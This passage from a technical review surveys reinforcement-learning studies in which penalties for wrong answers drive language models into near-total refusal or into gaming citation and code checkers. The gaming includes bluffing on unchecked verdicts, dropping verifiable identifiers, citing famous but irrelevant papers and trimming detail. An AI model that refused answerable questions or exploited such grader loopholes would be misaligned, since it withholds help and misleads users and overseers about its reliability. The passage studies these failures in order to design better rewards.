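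A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed by step 10, although this model refused more often from the start, answering only about half of the easy questions when it could refuse. The median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. The control rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.00. Few developers would train long enough to see such a recovery. DR Tulu's whole run was shorter, though steps are not equivalent across set-ups.

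These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Che and colleagues built the training mixture so that answering every question would lose points, and their two-token gate is simpler than an ordinary refusal. They did not test free-form refusals, where there is no fixed point at which the model must decide whether to answer.

### Refusals written as ordinary replies

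Two later studies let models write "I don't know" as part of a normal reply. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The model had to end each reply with a number or "I don't know". Before training, 70.1% of the answers it gave were correct, so answering every question would lose points at any $\lambda$ above 2.34.

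| Penalty weight λ | Break-even confidence | Runs | Held-out problems refused after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more in both |

At $\lambda = 2.9$, answering everything lost points at first, but the model kept answering because its accuracy rose above 75% within 40 steps. At $\lambda = 9.4$, it needed 90% accuracy to gain points and had reached only 77–80% when it stopped answering. It then refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model can therefore keep answering if it improves quickly enough, and a heavier penalty requires more improvement. One or two runs per penalty are too few to show exactly how large the penalty must be before the model stops answering.

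*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) is a much larger study, with 814 runs on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions without retrieval. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 1$. Yue and Vance used normalised GRPO and an unusually strong KL weight of 0.2 in almost all runs. In 31 runs, or 3.8%, the model ended up refusing at least 95% of new questions. Near-total refusal is therefore possible with a mild penalty and a strong KL weight, but it was uncommon here.

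Collapse into near-total refusal was more common where answering brought little gain. Four of the six runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B with reference answers on NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions, collapsed. Before training, the model scored 50.7 on new questions from this set, where refusing everything scores 50. Collapse also occurred in 17 of 91 runs in which the grader rejected some correct answers at random, which reduces the reward for answering.

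Refusal can also spread through one kind of question with little effect on others. In one setting, a strict judge model rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B then refused 98% of the questions about other former states' capitals that it could previously answer correctly, but at most 6% of those about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

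The questions here share a gate to some extent, as Che and colleagues' theory requires, but similar questions affect one another more. The earlier concern about verifiers with few books in their databases is therefore more plausible. If a model can stop naming one kind of capital after eleven wrongful rejections, it might also stop citing one kind of source.

### Training a confidence report instead

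Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question, and the system also produces a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. On average it is smallest when $c$ equals the true probability of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 points on average if it reports 0.70, and 0.27 if it reports 0.95. The push on the report is $2(q-c)$, which does not contain the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, so a report that is much too low still receives a strong correction.

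The term $\alpha Y$ rewards correct answers. Without it, training could improve the Brier score on hard questions by making the answers worse, because a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence loses 0.24 points, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence loses nothing. With any $\alpha$ above 1, higher accuracy raises the reward. Che and colleagues used 2.

After training, the system withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below the break-even level, much as GopherCite withheld low-scoring answers. Because $\lambda$ applies only at this stage, a developer can adjust how cautious the system is without retraining the model.

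This method started from the same mixture of hard and easy questions as the penalty but had the opposite effect. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage (the share of questions on which confidence cleared the threshold) rose from 47% to 78–81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier error fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The smaller model's reports were still too cautious, because coverage was measured on questions it got right more than 90% of the time. The single 7-billion-parameter run did better, ending with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier error of 0.05.

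Both models were from the Qwen2.5 family and gave short answers that a program could grade. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results may not carry over to confidence that a model states in words. A long cited report would also need a separate confidence for each claim or citation, which these experiments did not include.

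## When the penalty produces refusals

Two research groups trained the same two models with the same reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer (a penalty weight λ of 1). In one study, the models learned to abstain on a quarter to a third of the questions. In the other, one training run ended with the model refusing every question. The size of the penalty cannot explain this difference.

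### TruthRL: refusals without a collapse

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages for each. They explain the models' behaviour by the mix of answers in each group that GRPO compares. A "pro-abstention" group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, so training makes abstention more likely. An "anti-abstention" group contains abstentions and at least one correct answer. During training, the share of abstentions rose in pro-abstention groups and fell in anti-abstention groups.

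A single correct answer is not always enough to discourage abstention, however. At λ = 1, correct answers have to outnumber wrong ones, as these groups of eight illustrate:

| Correct | Abstentions | Wrong | Average reward | Advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.50 | +0.71 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | −0.75 | +1.73 |

A model that is usually wrong is therefore pushed towards abstention even on questions that it sometimes gets right.

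With retrieval, Llama's average results on four benchmarks were:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward (+1 if correct, otherwise −1) | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Ternary reward (+1, 0, −1) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward reduced wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and correct answers by 7.8, or about one correct answer lost for every four errors avoided. The model still answered more questions correctly than before training. The loss of correct answers was larger on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, where accuracy was 15.0% with the ternary reward and 26.1% with the binary one.

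A heavier penalty did not cause a collapse either. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstention on CRAG and kept the other two rewards fixed. The break-even formula converts each version to a value of λ:

| Reward for abstention | Equivalent λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

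The model did collapse when a simple rule-based verifier replaced the judge model. With λ still at 1, it answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and none correctly, and refused the rest. The verifier may have caused this by rejecting correct answers, the usual fault of rule-based verifiers. If a model is right half the time and the verifier accepts only half of its correct answers, answering earns −0.5 on average instead of 0. Some of Yue and Vance's runs with wrongful rejections also ended in near-total refusal, which supports this explanation.

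### KARL: the same reward without retrieval

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the ternary reward on Natural Questions without retrieval. Abstention rose rapidly in the first steps while accuracy fell, a pattern they call the "abstention trap". To find the cause, they sampled eight responses to each question and sorted each group of eight by the types of response it contained. Among the groups that can change how often a model abstains, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Early training therefore mostly reinforced abstention, before the model had learned to give more correct answers.

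The run with batches of 64 reached 100% abstention, at which point learning stopped. The early loss of accuracy was less severe with batches of 128 and 256.

Batch size alone cannot explain the collapse, because Wei and colleagues also used batches of 64, with the same KL weight of 0.001. Their models had up to 2,048 tokens to reason and answer, whereas the models in *KARL* had to answer directly within 64 tokens. The models in *KARL* also started with lower accuracy.

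The next table compares six results from the two papers, all with λ = 1. The *KARL* rows come from its main results, not from the run that reached 100% abstention. Starting accuracy covers only the questions the untrained model chose to answer. When this accuracy is above 50%, answering gains points on average.

| Model and task | Starting accuracy when answering | Abstained after training | Change in share of questions answered correctly |
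|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CRAG with retrieval | 56% | 32% | +1.4 points |
| Llama, CRAG with retrieval | 53% | 24% | +7.8 points |
| Llama, CRAG without retrieval | 47% | 45% | −1.4 points |
| Llama, Natural Questions without retrieval | 41% | 54% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen, CRAG without retrieval | 39% | 66% | −5.7 points |
| Qwen, Natural Questions without retrieval | 34% | 83% | −11.1 points |

The two models that started above 50% accuracy gained correct answers, while the other four lost them, and the losses grew as starting accuracy fell. Some of this loss is intended, since a model that is usually wrong should abstain more. But Qwen's accuracy on Natural Questions fell by nearly half, from 23.0% to 11.9%, while a binary reward raised it to 37.0%. These six results come from two papers with different prompts and training data, so they can only suggest a pattern.

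### A search agent that refused almost everything

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Answer or to Abstain* that a much smaller incentive caused a collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent over Wikipedia, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for replying "not enough information". Some agents began reinforcement learning from scratch, while others first imitated 5,000 successful search sessions produced by a larger model.

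The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and a dash marks a run the paper does not report.

| Payment for refusing | Equivalent λ | Refused, from scratch | Refused, after preparation | Accuracy, after preparation | Precision, after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.552 | 0.559 |
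| 0.05 | 0.05 | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 92.1% | 23.9% | 0.488 | 0.649 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | – | 33.8% | 0.469 | 0.708 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | – | 42.1% | 0.438 | 0.750 |
| 0.80 | 4 | – | 44.1% | 0.426 | 0.747 |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, an agent should refuse only if its chance of being right is below 5%. The agent that received no reward for refusing learned to answer 49.3% of the questions correctly, so the 0.05 reward prevented the other agent from learning a skill well within its ability. A prepared agent that received 0.80 for refusing, equivalent to a penalty about 76 times as heavy, still attempted more than half of the questions. Per hundred questions, it gave about 30 fewer wrong answers and 13 fewer correct ones than with no reward for refusing.

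Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to "lazy refusal", because refusing is much easier than completing a multi-step search. They do not report how often the agent succeeded before training. If it usually failed, many groups would have contained only wrong answers and refusals. Normalisation cancels the size of the reward in such groups, so 0.05 has the same effect as 0.80.

The two runs with a reward of 0.20 are the clearest comparison because they used the same model and differed only in preparation. Refusals fell from 92.1% to 23.9%. But besides improving the agent's searching, preparation also trained it on thousands of sessions that ended in an answer, so it may have refused less often from the start.

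A similar collapse can happen without language or normalisation. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network with 4 million parameters to navigate mazes. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and a smaller payment for going to a safe square that was easy to reach. They used RLOO, and the outcome depended on the payment:

- With a payment of 0.1, the network almost stopped using the safe square.
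- With 0.2, it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving.
- With 0.3 or more, it always went to the safe square.

The network learned a useful strategy only when the reward for the safe square was lower than the network's current success rate. The same reward could therefore cause a collapse early in training but be harmless later. Arora and colleagues also found that RLOO could lead a language model to abstain on every mathematics problem.

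### Competence, question mix and penalty size

The mix of training questions affects how often a model refuses, even without a reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues added unanswerable questions to the training set and kept a binary reward. Agents trained from scratch refused 6.0% of the test questions when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, 29.3% at 20%, and 52.2% at 30%. Accuracy was 0.305 at 30%, down from 0.472 when all the training questions were answerable.

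Prepared agents never refused more than 1.8% of questions. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but the benchmarks consist of answerable questions. The agents may have learned to refuse only unanswerable ones, which these benchmarks could not test.

In control runs by Che and colleagues, ignoring the rewards on hard questions was enough to prevent a collapse, which is stronger evidence that the mix matters.

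The experiments of Wei and colleagues and the mathematics runs of Bottman and Oblomkov show that penalty size matters within a single set-up, but λ is a poor predictor of refusal across set-ups. A value of 0.05 led to near-total refusal in an unprepared search agent, while values of 3 and 4 did not in models that started with better skills.

The comparisons suggest that the right λ depends on how often the model earns the reward for a correct answer early in training. A more competent model earns it more often, while hard questions and wrongful rejections make it less frequent. No study here varied all of these factors independently, so their relative importance is uncertain.

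### Setting the abstention reward for each question

Zhang and colleagues propose AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), which replaces the fixed payment with one that depends on the question. Before this training starts, a version of the agent that does not abstain attempts each question several times. Let $p$ be its success rate, with a minimum of 0.05. The basic payment for refusing is

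$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

The "courage" factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes refusing less attractive:

| Success rate $p$ | Payment with γ = 1 | Payment with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Answering earns more than the basic reward when $p$ is above about 25% with $\gamma = 0.2$, or above 50% with $\gamma = 1$.

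A second step adjusts the payment if the agent refuses too often or too rarely. Let $\mu$ be the expected refusal rate, which is 1 minus the batch average of $p^{\gamma}$, and let $u$ be the actual rate. The final payment is

$$r = \begin{cases} R_{\text{base}} - \dfrac{u-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(R_{\text{base}}+1) & \text{if } u \ge \mu \\[2ex] R_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{\mu-u}{\mu}\,(1-R_{\text{base}}) & \text{if } u < \mu \end{cases}$$

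Suppose the base reward for a refusal is 0.21 and the expected refusal rate is 20%. If the agent refuses 60% of the time, the reward falls to about −0.40, below the 0 it gets for a wrong answer. If it refuses only 10% of the time, the reward rises to about 0.60. In practice, the system smooths the refusal rate over several batches and changes the reward in steps to reduce the effect of random variation.

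The correction has to act before all responses become refusals, because a group made up only of refusals provides no training signal, even when each refusal receives a reward of −1. In the reported runs, refusal rates settled within 20 to 30 steps, and none of the agents collapsed.

| Agent | Accuracy | Refused | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no payment | 0.493 | 1.7% | 0.500 | 0.496 |
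| From scratch, γ = 0.2 | 0.459 | 24.6% | 0.591 | 0.515 |
| Prepared, no payment | 0.552 | 1.2% | 0.559 | 0.556 |
| Prepared, γ = 0.2 | 0.529 | 19.2% | 0.662 | 0.585 |

For the prepared agent, precision rose by 10.3 points and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The choice of $\gamma$ still matters. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent trained from scratch refused 36.0% of the questions, yet its precision was 0.475, lower than with no reward for refusing.

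RA-F1 (reliability-aware F1) is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy. If an agent attempts $n$ of $N$ questions and gets $k$ right, this works out as

$$\text{RA-F1} = \frac{2k}{N+n}$$

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if correct, 2 to the numerator, so it raises RA-F1 on average when its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.585, that threshold is 29%, equivalent to λ = 0.41. RA-F1 therefore favours agents trained with mild penalties. A developer who places a high priority on avoiding errors might prefer the agent with a fixed reward of 0.80, which was wrong on 13.3% of the questions, compared with 27.9% for AWA-RL at $\gamma = 0.2$.

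AWA-RL's advantage over fixed refusal rewards is much clearer when training from scratch, where every positive fixed reward caused a collapse. After preparation, a fixed reward of 0.20 gave 23.9% refusals and an accuracy of 0.488, while AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.25$ gave 22.5% and 0.509. That accuracy gap is about as large as the one between two from-scratch runs with neither a refusal reward nor unanswerable questions, which scored 0.472 and 0.493. Zhang and colleagues did not test the per-question reward and the batch correction separately, so it is unclear which one prevents the collapse.

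Wei and colleagues tried a simpler reward based on question difficulty, giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Llama's average accuracy fell from 44.4% to 42.1%, and its share of wrong answers hardly changed. They suggest that the difficulty labels became outdated as the model improved. AWA-RL's success rates also come from before training, but they are graded, and the batch correction can partly compensate.

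### Estimating difficulty during training

*KARL* avoids outdated estimates by using the answers GRPO already samples. If at least one of the eight responses is correct, the method treats the question as solvable and gives +1 for correct answers and −1 for errors and abstentions. If none is correct, abstentions receive +1 and errors −1.

Under this rule, answering requires a higher chance of being right as attempts become rarer. In a group with seven attempts and one abstention, the normalised advantages favour answering if each attempt has more than about a 22% chance of being right. With only one attempt, that threshold rises to 50%, the same as with λ = 1, because a single attempt is less likely to reveal that the question is solvable.

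Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this rule and the other half give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups of errors and abstentions then have no effect on the second half of the questions, which gives the model time to improve its answers. In the second stage, all questions use the new rule. The results on Natural Questions were:

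| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

*KARL* recovered many correct answers but also produced more wrong ones. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, Llama scores 26.0 points per hundred questions with *KARL* and 23.4 with the fixed reward, while Qwen scores 2.1 with *KARL* and 6.8 with the fixed reward. Qwen's many refusals were therefore a reasonable response to the fixed reward, even though they made the model much less useful.

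In tests with Llama, both stages mattered. Using the new rule from the start raised abstention to 50.0% and lowered accuracy to 36.0%. Using only the binary reward in the first stage eliminated abstention, and the second stage could not restore it because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reinforce. The training questions also have to include some the model cannot answer. After training on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and was wrong on 51.0%.

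Arora and colleagues change how training weighs successes instead of estimating difficulty. Let $c$ be the value of a safe fallback such as abstaining, $p_S$ the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

The logarithms make successes count for more when they are rare. In a group with one success, five fallbacks and two errors, and with $c = 0.4$, the success has a weight of about 0.67 and each fallback about 0.07, before subtracting the average. With ordinary rewards, the success would get 1 and each fallback 0.4. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a model trained this way with $c = 0.8$ was wrong 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% at $c = 0$, and solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems. These experiments did not involve retrieval or citations.

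### When the safe response is a bluff

A low success rate can also teach a model to make unsupported claims. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with a task in which a model judges whether a Python function is correct. Answering "buggy" earns $r$ points, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. Answering "correct" earns $b$ points and is never checked. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while looking for a failing input earns $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the model finds one. They predict that the model will learn to bluff when $pr/b$ is below 1.

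The break-even rule for abstention is a special case, with $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1+\lambda$ after adding $\lambda$ to every reward. Training leads to refusals or bluffs depending on which response earns points without being checked.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on code, logic and mathematics with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run with a starting ratio above 1 ended in collapse. At 0.95, both code models almost stopped reporting bugs. On a logic task, however, all four runs at 0.95 recovered, because the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 during training.

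A control tested whether improvement was the reason by rewarding attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a real checker stayed honest, while all nine with random rewards collapsed.

Much larger rewards for honest attempts caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Starting with a generous reward and reducing it once the model had improved worked better. On a harder logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where models without the generous phase fell to between 4% and 15%. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small λ and raise it as accuracy improves, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test that.

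None of these runs involved citations, but a citation reward that gives points for any retrieved ID without checking support leaves a similar gap.

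## How models avoid the penalty without refusing

A model that keeps answering can still lower its expected penalty by changing what it cites or how much it says. Some of these changes help the reader, such as dropping a reference that the model cannot recall properly. Others protect the score and make the answer less useful. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Way of avoiding the penalty | Evidence |
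|---|---|
| Cite fewer sources | Seen in a few answers before training, but training did not make it more common |
| Leave out identifiers that a program can check | Observed in one experiment without retrieval |
| Cite famous papers that do not fit the question | Observed in the same experiment, in few examples |
| Cite every retrieved document | Predicted |
| Leave out detail | Observed in long answers and image captions |
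| Add true but irrelevant facts | Observed in long answers |
| Copy the source text | Observed in an insurance model |
| Hedge | Observed after training on a judge's preferences, but not traced to a citation penalty |

### Goyal's citation experiment

In a student project at Stanford (2026), Goyal trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to give real references when answering medical questions. The models had no search tool, so they had to recall references from memory. The results apply only partly to retrieval-grounded models, which can copy sources from the prompt.

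If a reference has a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, the verifier looks it up in CrossRef and compares the registered title with the one the model gave. If there is no DOI or the lookup fails, the verifier searches CrossRef and OpenAlex, another index of publications, for the title and authors. It accepts a reference when the title closely matches an indexed one and a combined score for title, authors, journal and year reaches 70.

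On 47 test references, the verifier accepted no invented ones and wrongly rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. It rejected only 12 references in total, so at most 12 were invented, which is too few to show that the verifier never accepts an invented reference.

Let $N$ be the number of references in an answer, $k$ the number of sentences without a citation and $|S|$ the number of all sentences. The reward is

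$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

An answer without references receives a reward of −1. For a test question about the symptoms and treatment of irritable bowel syndrome, the 8-billion-parameter model's best answer before training had eight references, two of them real. If every sentence carried a citation, that answer would receive $(2-12)/8 = -1.25$. After training, five of nine references were real, which would give $(5-8)/9 = -0.33$.

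Goyal trained the models with GRPO in groups of four answers and tested them on 40 separate questions, with four answers to each. The 8-billion-parameter model did best after 750 steps. By then, the share of its references that were fabricated had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, while the number of references per answer had changed little, from 7.2 to 7.7. The average reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions, which would rarely happen by chance. Much of the gain came from a drop in the share of answers with only invented references, from 39% to 28%.

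The improvement at step 750 may be somewhat overstated, because Goyal chose the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions. By the end of training, the fabrication rate had risen again, to 79.7%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training fabricated 68.5% of its references, so size helped more than the penalty did.

### Why citing nothing would have scored higher

Goyal writes that the −1 for an answer without references removes the incentive to cite nothing. A calculation made here from the published figures suggests that it did not. If a share $q$ of the references is real and every sentence has a citation, the answer earns

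$$q - 2(1-q) = 3q - 2$$

The average reward is above −1, the reward for citing nothing, only when $q$ is above one third. The model's references were real 14.5% of the time before training and 23.3% at best, which gave average rewards of −1.56 and −1.31. It would have scored higher at both points by citing nothing. Even the 70-billion-parameter model would have averaged about −1.06.

GRPO would also have reinforced an answer without references if the model had produced one. For example, a group might contain two answers with only invented references (−2 each), one with two real references out of eight (−1.25) and one with no references (−1). The answer with no references would have the largest advantage, +1.26, compared with +0.70 for the one with two real references.

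The model did not learn to avoid the penalty by citing nothing, since its number of references stayed steady. Perhaps it almost never wrote an answer without references, so GRPO had none to reinforce. The averages also come from the test questions, whereas the training questions were about COVID-19. If the model could recall more of the COVID-19 literature, citing nothing would have been less advantageous during training.

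Lowering the reward for citing nothing would close the escape but weaken the penalty. The next table applies the break-even formula to Goyal's reward, leaving out the small charge for uncited sentences:

| Reward for citing nothing | Share of real references needed to beat it | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 2 |
| −1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| −1.5 | 17% | 0.2 |
| −2 | 0% | 0 |

The penalty of 2 therefore had the same effect as a λ of only 0.5. At −2, an answer with no references could never score higher than one with some, but an answer full of invented references would score as well as one with none. For a model that can recall few real papers, no setting discourages both fabrication and empty reference lists.

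A model could also cite only the papers it remembers best. Because the reward divides by $N$, a short list can score as high as a long one. Suppose an answer has five sentences with one reference each, and the model is 90% sure that the first reference is real and 20% sure of each of the others. Citing all five scores −0.98 on average. Citing only the first scores 0.62, which is 0.70 for the reference minus 0.08 for the four uncited sentences. The deduction for uncited sentences is at most 0.1, too small to offset the gain of 1.60.

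Some answers already fitted this pattern before training. Answers with a positive reward had 2.5 references on average, compared with 7.2 for all answers. At step 750, the averages were 7.5 and 7.7, which Goyal takes as strong evidence that the model was not gaming the reward. But only three of 160 answers (1.9%) had a positive reward before training, and only four (2.5%) did at step 750. The overall average is better evidence because it covers every answer and changed little.

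Shao and colleagues penalize missing citations more heavily, since their support score treats a claim that lacks a needed citation like one with a bad source. But the judge determines which claims need a citation, so a model might learn to write statements too general to need one. This is a prediction, and they do not report observing it.

### Missing DOIs and famous papers

In Goyal's experiment, the references changed much more in form than in number. The share with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. An invented DOI may belong to a different paper, and the verifier then rejects the reference. Goyal concludes that the model learned not to fabricate DOIs.

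Dropping a wrong DOI can also get a reference to a real paper accepted, because the title search may then find the paper. Part of the fall in fabrication may therefore come from the change of format rather than better recall. Goyal could measure this by removing the DOIs from the untrained model's references and checking them again. Without the DOI, readers also lose the quickest way to find the paper.

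The trained model also used well-known sources more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 answers. This can help readers, since famous papers are often reliable. On a cancer question, for example, the model learned to cite the landmark immunotherapy trials.

Citing well-known papers worked badly on a question about how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. Before training, the model cited a study on that subject. Afterwards it cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward doesn't measure relevance, so training did not favour the liver enzyme study. The average reward also fell more on this question than on any other, so citing famous papers did not reliably earn points.

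One question and one journal are weak evidence for a general drift, and Goyal did not measure relevance across all 40 questions. The model's five most common references made up 1.6% of all citations both before and after training, so it was not simply repeating a few safe titles.

Checking citations against the retrieval log would reject a famous paper that the model cited from memory, while checking whether the cited paper supports the claim would catch one that the model had retrieved but that was irrelevant.

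### Citing every retrieved document

A log check ignores what a document contains, so a model could pass it by citing everything it retrieved. The list would probably include whatever passage supported the answer. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this in their search agent and added a penalty for redundant or irrelevant citations. They give no example of an agent that cited everything, so this behaviour remains a prediction.

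Besides the reward for answering or abstaining, $R$, their training uses two scores from a judge model. Coverage, $C$, measures how much of the necessary evidence the cited documents contain. Redundancy, $D$, runs from 0 when every citation is useful to 1 when more than about half are not. The advantage of an answer is

$$A = 2\tilde{R} + 3\tilde{C} - \tilde{D}$$

The tilde marks a score that the program has normalised within the group, as GRPO does with the total reward.

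The redundancy penalty can be too weak to stop a model from citing everything. Suppose half of the answers in a group cite everything, with full coverage and a redundancy of 1, while the other half cite a few relevant documents, with half the coverage and a redundancy of 0. If all of them earn the same $R$, citing everything has an advantage of $3-1=+2$ and citing selectively has an advantage of −2, so training favours citing everything.

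If the selective answers already contained all the evidence, every answer in the group would have the same coverage, and only redundancy would affect the advantage. Citing everything would then have an advantage of −1. The redundancy penalty works best once the model can pick out the right documents. A heavier penalty would discourage unnecessary citations earlier, but it could make a model drop useful sources when it can't reliably tell which ones matter.

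Su and colleagues also guard against the possibility that an agent will keep searching to avoid writing the review. Their reward encourages necessary searches and discourages endless ones.

### Leaving out detail

A model can also avoid errors by making fewer claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this as a common failure in its experiments, where models gave overly brief or uninformative answers.

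The paper tested two reward terms meant to counter this avoidance. One gave a point when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. The other compared the number of claims in the answer with the number in the original model's answer. The first term barely raised the number of claims. Across the experiments, answers with more claims tended to be less accurate.

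Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, studied long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, written without retrieval or citations. A program split each answer into claims and checked them by web search. Let $T$ be the number of claims and $F$ the number that the search results supported. The reward for a correctly formatted answer was

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda_d \log(1+F) + \mu\,w$$

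The first term rewards precision, the share of claims with support, and the second rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
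|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda_d = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda_d = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda_d = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues write that a reward for factuality alone led to much shorter answers. But in this comparison, the precision term alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The "+1" in the formula may be part of the reason. With it, an answer consisting of one supported claim earns 0.50 and one consisting of ten earns 0.91, whereas both would otherwise earn 1.

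Under the precision term, an extra claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported is above $F/(T+1)$. This threshold is always slightly below the answer's current precision, so a claim of typical quality still raises the expected reward. The threshold rises as the model improves. Calculated from the average $F$ and $T$, it goes from about 54% before reinforcement learning to 73% after, which is roughly equivalent to raising λ from 1.2 to 2.7.

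Detail did fall in an earlier stage of the same project. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, measuring precision without the "+1". The number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, although a new answer format introduced in the same stage may have contributed.

The clearest evidence that heavier error weights cost detail comes from image captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters by GRPO. A judge model compared each caption with a reference caption and the image, then graded each error as minor (mostly style), medium (missing or incomplete facts) or major (false statements). The test covered 160 images:

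| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With the heaviest weights, each caption had on average 0.86 fewer hallucinations and 0.43 more missing facts, or about one added omission for every two hallucinations avoided. The weight on omissions also rose, but by less than the weight on false statements. The same judge model supplied the rewards and counted the errors, which may affect the totals. Human experts agreed with 87% of the labels they checked.

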